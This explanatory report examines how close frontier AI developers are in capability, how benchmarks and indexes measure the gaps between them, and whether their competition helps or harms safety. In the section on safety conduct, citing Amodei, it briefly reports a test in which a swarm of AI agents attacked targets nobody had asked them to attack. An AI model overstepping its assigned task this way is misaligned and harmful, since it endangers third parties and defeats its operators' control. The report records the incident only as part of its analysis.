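# How close frontier AI developers are in capability, and whether their competition affects safety

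## What it means for AI developers to be close

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The "frontier" is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given date. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near that level. Other American and Chinese companies are some months behind, and a single release can change the order. People inside and outside these companies disagree about how this closeness affects safety. Some expect close rivals to hurry and take less care, while others expect them to examine and restrain one another. The answer depends largely on what "close" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

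### The main developers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Its newest model is Claude Fable 5.2. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between the two companies led to a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Google also designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and can put its models straight into its search engine and phones. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, expects these assets to pay for better models in the medium term.

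Two other American developers have large resources but a smaller following. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which makes Grok and is now often called SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models and runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. Pejic thinks that neither Grok nor Llama has much influence in the market, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other companies' models.

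The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Around that time, a press article, *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, placed models from Alibaba and Z.ai "not far behind" the American leaders. Chinese developers are much further behind in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

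### Models, benchmarks and releases

Developers train a model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. A computer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts text well and completes tasks. Training and running models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. In Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, all three developers studied (Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai) spent more on this computing power, or "compute", than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

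A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The SpireClimb benchmark, for example, measures how often a model wins the video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to paid work, with 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Because any one test measures only part of what a model can do, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

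A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, sometimes in stages. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else on 13 October. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Many Chinese models are open-weight. But downloading a model does not reveal how to make it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that a strict definition of open source requires.

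An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained but not offered to the public, though the developer may already use it in its own work. The "public frontier" includes only released models, so it can be less advanced than the true frontier, which includes unreleased models too.

### Four senses of closeness

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. In January Alder released a model that scores 150 on a benchmark, and it has released nothing since. In December Birch released a model that scores 149. A customer comparing the two public models that month would call the companies level. But Alder has three times Birch's computing power, and since June its staff have worked with an unreleased model that would score 170. Birch has nothing better than the model it sells, so a Birch engineer who knew about Alder's advantages would consider Birch behind.

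The capability gap is the difference in score between two developers' best models on a stated measure at a stated date. This is the gap the customer is looking at, and between Alder's and Birch's public models it is one point. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models tied at about 174 on the ECI in late November. The gap depends on the measure. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index overall and in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Equal scores also don't show how good either model is at a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard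 for an employee.

Measuring the gap in time gives a different answer. The lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches a given level. Alder passed one level in January, and Birch reached it eleven months later. How many points a month of lag is worth depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla cites an average gap of 8 ECI points, or about four months, between the best open-weight and closed models, which is two points a month. If progress sped up to ten points a month, a four-month lag would be 40 points. *Could a company overpower nations*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, but if AI accelerates AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a far larger difference in capability.

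Companies with similarly capable models today may also differ in the resources they have to build the next one. Compute is the easiest of these resources to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that each of five developers used for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

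| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Meta was close to Anthropic in computing power but not in the other senses. Its laboratory had perhaps five-sixths as much, yet a year later Pejic still did not count it as a contender. The ranking by computing power has probably changed since, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent, rather than own, nearly all the chips they use, and some of the companies that rent out computing power are competitors. Google is one,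 and SpaceX, whose customers include Anthropic and Google, is another.

Closeness in this sense also includes revenue and staff. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts Anthropic's revenue far below OpenAI's at the start of 2024 and almost level with it by 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was ahead, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of employees, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind.

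Unreleased models are the hardest to compare. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its models predict text, on which lower numbers are better. Parekh reads it as showing about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. So OpenAI's internal model is ahead of its public one. The chart doesn't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic's unreleased models, because each developer calculates this number on its own data. Similarly, Birch could not learn of Alder's 170 from public scores.

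### Safety conduct, safe models and two kinds of competition

"Safety" also covers two things. Safety conduct is what a developer does to limit harm from its models: testing, safeguards, disclosure, delay, and security against theft and intrusion. Publishing a safety policy is one example, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have done so. Model safety depends on what the model does, or helps people do, once it is in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, links the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and tests, and that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

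A developer's care only partly determines how much harm its models do. A careless developer may do little damage if its model is weak, and a careful developer's precautions may not be enough if its model is very capable. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), makes a similar point about a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe.

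A developer can also change its conduct without changing its model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they weigh a model's risk against what rivals already offer. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a company that does this might lower its protections after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

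Competition also needs to be divided by what the companies are competing for. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists several things they race for: talent, the best models, the top test scores, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) and "RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). These prizes work differently from market share.

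Competition for customers goes on indefinitely, and more than one company can do well at it. Pejic reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. A company that loses a customer can later win that customer back with a better product or a lower price. Companies have to release something to compete for customers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this kind of commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

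In a race to reach some level of capability first, coming second may be worth much less than winning if the winner can use its model to pull further ahead. Alder could win such a race with a model it has not released. A developer that thinks mainly about this race therefore has reason to hurry its training and internal use even when its sales are secure. The same company can be in this race and also compete for customers, with different rivals in each.

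### Two arguments about close rivals

The mutual-restraint argument holds that close rivals make one another safer. It has five premises and needs every one of them.

1. Rivals are close. At least two developers have models of similar capability, and neither can count on leaving the other behind soon.
2. Closeness lets them understand and test each other's work. People who have built a comparable model know where such models tend to fail, and can tell a serious safeguard from a decorative one. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described a plan for testing of this kind.
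3. They have a motive to expose each other's failings or match each other's precautions. Alder may gain customers if it shows that Birch's model is unsafe. If Birch attracts good engineers because of its safety work, Alder has a reason to copy that work. Amodei tries to strengthen the second motive by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them.
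4. Exposure or matching changes conduct. A developer whose rival has embarrassed or outdone it tests more thoroughly, adds safeguards or delays a release. Better publicity alone would not be enough. When developers raise their safety effort to match or beat a rival's, the result is a race to the top.
5. This outweighs the pressure to hurry. Closeness gives Birch the means to check Alder, and it also gives Alder cause to fear for its sales and its lead, so the added care has to be greater than the care lost to haste.

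The opposing argument is that close competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety. On this view, a developer that holds a model back for two months of testing may lose customers or first place to a rival with a similar model, so each developer cuts its safety work because it expects the others to do the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls the present race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

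## How the gap between developers is measured

The claim that rivals are close rests mostly on four measures. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, each combine many benchmarks into one score. Arena collects votes from users, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can finish. These measures use different scales, so a gap on one can't be compared directly with a gap on another, and converting any gap into a lead in months requires further assumptions.

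### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models are harder to compare when they haven't taken the same tests, which is often the case. Epoch AI also finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. The ECI addresses this by estimating both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Suppose Alder's model has taken tests A and B, and Birch's has taken B and C. If enough other models have taken at least two of the three tests, their results show how hard the tests are relative to one another, so Alder's score on A can be compared with Birch's on C.

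The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how steeply the predicted score rises with capability around that point.

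Benchmark slopes differ a lot, so the same ECI gap can look small or large in raw scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. If one model is 4 points below that difficulty and another is 4 points above it, the formula predicts scores of 42% and 58% on WeirdML, but 30% and 70% on ARC-AGI.

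Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Google DeepMind, one of the developers on the index, funded the original paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

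The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change its predictions. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale itself, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 174 has meaning only relative to other scores, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as a model at 80.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

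The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) is simpler. The company runs nine tests on each model and takes a weighted average.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
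| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making up answers | 15% |
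| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions in many fields | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, so Artificial Analysis converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. The test has a weight of 15%, so this result adds 9.8 points to the model's index score.

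Which tests to include and how they are weighted are judgements about what matters, and changing them can change the gap. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 of the index, but 12 points behind under version 5, which came out in October 2026 with several new tests. The version 5 figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer, Moonshot AI, hadn't yet published the model's weights. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind.

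Epoch estimates difficulty from the data rather than setting it by hand, but its results also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same.

### Arena ratings

Arena, whose earlier name was LMArena, uses no answer key. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. On the Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

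$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Leaving ties aside, voters comparing two models 39 points apart would pick the higher-rated one about 56% of the time, because $1/(1 + 10^{-39/400})$ is about 0.56, and the lower-rated one about 44% of the time. For a difference of 25 points, they would pick the higher-rated model about 54% of the time.

Stating such a gap as a percentage of the rating is a mistake, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose Alder's model has a rating of 1,489 and Birch's has 1,450. The difference is 2.7% of Birch's rating. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, that percentage would fall to 1.6%, but all the predicted win rates would stay the same. The win rate of 56% at least describes how often Alder's model is expected to beat Birch's.

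A win rate measures voters' preferences, which are only loosely tied to capability. Two models of very different ability can both write a good thank-you letter, and a voter may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. If most requests are easy, a much more capable model could have a win rate not far above 50%.

Ratings also come with margins of error. LMArena reports a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could have given all the models' margins. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published rating code, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086), and a preview of Grok 3 has 1,071 (1,064 to 1,079). The two intervals overlap, so o3's higher rating doesn't guarantee a higher rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval ends at 1,067, below the start of o3's, so o3 is clearly ahead of it.

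Those margins don't account for selective publication. If a developer tests many versions in private and publishes only the best score, that score may partly reflect luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers did this on Arena without disclosing it. Arena replied that the paper overstates the effect and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model.

### Time horizons

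METR measures capability in units of human time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of benchmark difficulty.

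A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The figure doesn't mean that an employer could give the model any two hours of a person's job, because METR's tasks are a narrow sample of work and a 50% failure rate is high. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its horizon is longer than the longest tasks, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

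The gap on this scale is the ratio between two horizons. If Alder's horizon is eight hours and Birch's is four, the gap is one doubling, the same as between two hours and one. Time has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense here in a way that "2.7% higher" doesn't on Arena, but a horizon twice as long doesn't imply twice the capability.

The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a linear fit to their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. When the ECI launched in 2025, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a leader 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

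### From points to months

A gap in ECI points can be converted to time by dividing it by the yearly rise in the top score, but the result can differ from Epoch AI's own estimate of the lag. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that held the top ECI score on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models converts to about seven months. Epoch AI, which measured that gap, put the average lag at four months.

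Epoch calculated the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and the average over all the days is four months.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch re-estimated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an older leader in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required a higher central score, the lag grew to six months. The choice of standard therefore accounts for about two of the three months between the two answers.

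Most of the remaining month probably comes from the frontier rising in jumps, when developers release models. On 1 May 2026, the leader in Epoch's data was GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. On the trend line, that 7.8-point gap equals six to seven months. But the frontier didn't pass 151.6 until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, and counting from the day before gives a lag of 5.4 months. If Kimi K2.6 also beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the re-estimates, the starting date moves to 10 December, the day before GPT-5.2 took the lead, and the lag falls to 4.7 months or less.

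The two methods' estimates can also diverge in a single day. GPT-5.5 Pro's release on 23 April widened the gap with Kimi K2.6 from 6.1 points to 7.8. Kimi K2.6's lag grew by more than a month on the trend line, but by one day on the calendar.

Epoch has good reason to use its generous standard, because under the stricter one a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by months. On 19 April, the day before Kimi K2.6 came out, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 to GPT-5's 150.00. Under the stricter rule GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was counted from before GPT-5's release in August 2025 and came to more than eight months. The release of Kimi K2.6 the next day cut the open-weight lag to five months.

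Scores also change later, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in. By September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were 10.7 points apart, although neither model had changed, and the trend line would put that gap at nine months. The calendar count under the stricter rule would still start on 17 November, because Kimi K2.6's new score, like its old one, fell between the scores of the models that led before and after that date.

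The line rises about 1.2 points a month, so dividing Epoch's 8 points by its four months gives the wrong rate for the frontier, two points a month. But the line may be out of date. It predicts a frontier of 168.6 for 26 November 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next leading model. Parekh reported a score of about 174 for late November, near the top of that range. If the frontier has sped up, 8 points represents less than the seven months of progress that the line implies.

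The calendar count is the better record of how long a follower took to reach a level a leader had already reached, but it is a poor predictor of how long the follower will need to match today's leader. The trend line gives a rough estimate of that time, and only if the follower improves at about the frontier's pace.

### Margins, saturation, effort and cost

Small leads on these indexes are often meaningless. In Epoch's September data, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Those numbers don't establish which model was more capable, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal either. The errors in their scores can move together, because an odd result on a shared benchmark may shift both. It is therefore safer to calculate the difference between the two models in each re-estimate, as Epoch did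 for the open-weight comparison.

The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index and has 70 tasks, so each task is worth about 0.2 points. If GPT-6 Astra had passed about five more tasks, the two models would have tied.

Saturation makes gaps look smaller than they are. On ARC-AGI, with the slope and difficulty given earlier, the ECI formula predicts about 99% for a model with an ECI of 166 and nearly 100% for a model with an ECI of 174, so an 8-point gap appears as about one percentage point. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, in September 2026 because it was saturated. A test that is far too hard also hides gaps, because every model scores close to zero.

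Making a test harder widens the measured gap between models. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. On the 40 that remain, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both had also solved the 30 removed problems, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on all 70, a gap of 6 points instead of 11.

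Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much computing they do before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum. That 23-point difference is far larger than the 8 points between it and Google's best model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon. A reader can therefore learn very little from comparing one developer's model at maximum effort with another's at a lower setting. Epoch's data doesn't show this effect, because it lists the same ECI for GPT-5.5 at low and very high effort.

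Models cost more to run at higher effort. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5, but cost $1.27 per task, about an eighth as much. A laboratory that wants the best possible research assistant may not care about the difference in price, but a company that runs a million tasks a month certainly will, and it might reasonably conclude that OpenAI was ahead.

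Scores also depend on the tools a model can use. Artificial Analysis lets models run Python code on the physics problems but gives them no tools for HLE-Diamond, so a developer's own result with tools may not be comparable. The ECI combines scores from different sources, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that those from outside Epoch generally come from varying setups. Some come from the developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards partly to offset this.

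### How one score can hide opposite strengths

Ranking models by a single number assumes that ability is one thing that a model has more or less of. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and they looked for places where it fails. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things. They also cite Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that two patterns explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

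A weighted average can hide differences between models when their strengths offset each other. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode but lost to it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test counts for 15% of the index, so each result shifts the gap between the two models by 0.6 points, in opposite directions, and the differences cancel out. Across the nine tests, six models took first place.

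Separate scores for each field recover some of this information. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but is weaker elsewhere. For safety, a single field may matter more than the average. Two developers' models could have the same general score while only one is good at breaking into computers, and its developer would need stronger safeguards.

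### What a fair comparison must state

A fair comparison of two developers must specify the exact models, the date, and whether the public can use them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limits its leaderboard to generally available models, so a lead there is only over other public models. The comparison must also include the name and version of the measure, each model's effort setting and tools, and, for buyers, the cost. It should give the difference with a margin of error where one exists, and list any field in which the order reverses. If the gap is given in months, the comparison must specify whether it was calculated from a trend line or from release dates, and what counted as catching up.

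As of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Both were public models run at maximum effort, and they cost $10.04 and $6.24 per task, respectively. Anthropic's model did better on the main coding test and OpenAI's on the main science test, and different results on a handful of tasks could have reversed the overall order. Reporting only that Anthropic leads by one point would therefore make readers think the index had settled which company was ahead.

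## How close the developers are now

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two developers closest in capability at the end of 2026, and Google has nearly caught up with them since September. Meta and SpaceXAI scored almost as high as the leaders on one widely used index in the summer and autumn, but fell well behind when the index changed its tests. The best Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind by most measures.

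### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share first place on the ECI, as Parekh reported, but Claude Fable 5.2 has a small lead on the Artificial Analysis index. It scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which had 57. Google's newest model scores 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

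The last column of this table gives ratings on AA-Briefcase, the test of multi-week office projects.

| Developer | ECI | Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | AA-Briefcase rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, 26 November) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) | 1,812 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, 27 October) |
| OpenAI | 174 (GPT-6.2 Astra, 26 November) | about 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November) | below 1,812 (27 October) |
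| Google | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon, 23 October) | 61 (Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November) | 1,700 (Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November) |
| Meta | 155 (Muse Spark, out since April 2026) | 50 or less (27 October) | 1,659 (Muse Wonder, 28 October) |
| SpaceXAI | 147 (Grok 4, out since July 2025) | 50 or less (27 October) | 1,638 (Grok 4.7, 28 October) |

The scores in the ECI column for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are for older models, so they understate how capable all three developers are now. Google has released three more models since Gemini 4 Argon, and the latest scores 11 points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index.

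Google's position changed quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart put Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out that month, at 157 on the ECI and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Google gained those 9 points in about a month, whereas the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year would have taken nearly eight. Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October with a score of 59, although it was available only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it twelve days later.

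Parekh calls the frontier "a two-horse race". That fits the revenue figures but is hard to reconcile with an index on which Google and OpenAI are one point apart.

Tests built from paid work are less conclusive. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it reported 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best public model. GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced GPT-6 Astra by 17 November. Anthropic also reported about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5, which had tied with GPT-6 Astra on the ECI at 169. The 20-point gap is therefore between Anthropic's newest model and the previous generation from both companies. Fable 5.2's gain is large for a model only 5 points higher on the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same ECI score as Fable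 5.2, so it may have made a similar gain.

Other tests of work tasks don't show Anthropic so far ahead. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they found it weak at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

Artificial Analysis also found no improvement in OpenAI's new model as a coding agent, a model that uses tools to work through a programming job. On its separate index for such agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Each model ran inside its own developer's coding software, so the scores partly reflect differences in that software. Neon cost $6.86 per task and Fable 5.2 cost $15.47.

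The cost difference is even wider on the main index. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, compared with $6.44 and 21 minutes for Neon. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at roughly a dollar per task, about 15% of what GPT-6 Astra cost. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A customer with easier work could reasonably treat all three companies as equals and choose on price.

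### Meta and SpaceXAI

In August, Meta and SpaceXAI seemed to have rejoined the leaders. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said the two companies, "long stuck in AI's second tier", had closed the gap. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". By early September, Meta ranked third among developers on the Artificial Analysis index and SpaceXAI fourth.

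Meta got closer still in October. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes scores apparently from the version of the index before version 5, lists Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 55.8. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0 at an effort setting below its maximum, and GPT-6 Astra scored no more than 53.2.

Version 5 came out about two weeks after Muse Wonder Full and reversed this order. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Gemini 4 Argon was sixth at 50, so no model from Meta or SpaceXAI can have scored higher. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 57. Meta's best model had been more than 2 points ahead of it and was now at least 7 points behind, though neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis now lists Grok 4.6 at 31, down from 61 in August.

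Harder tests lower most models' scores, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well as before, so difficulty can't fully explain the declines. Version 5 gives more weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It also adds a large test of scientific work and drops three older tests. Artificial Analysis made these changes together, so the totals can't show whether Meta and SpaceXAI had tuned their models to familiar tests or their models were weaker at the new tasks.

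Models that rank below the leader overall can still beat it on some tests. Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model, 33%, on questions about long professional documents. Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 both beat Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 1,609 on AA-Briefcase in the same week that Carbon took first place on the overall index.

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model had matched that by July 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with slightly more than three months in first place.

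Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026 show how often first place changed hands over the preceding winter.

| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |

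These leads lasted a month on average. A company can lead for longer than any of its models if one of them overtakes another. OpenAI, for example, led for 70 days from 11 December with two successive models.

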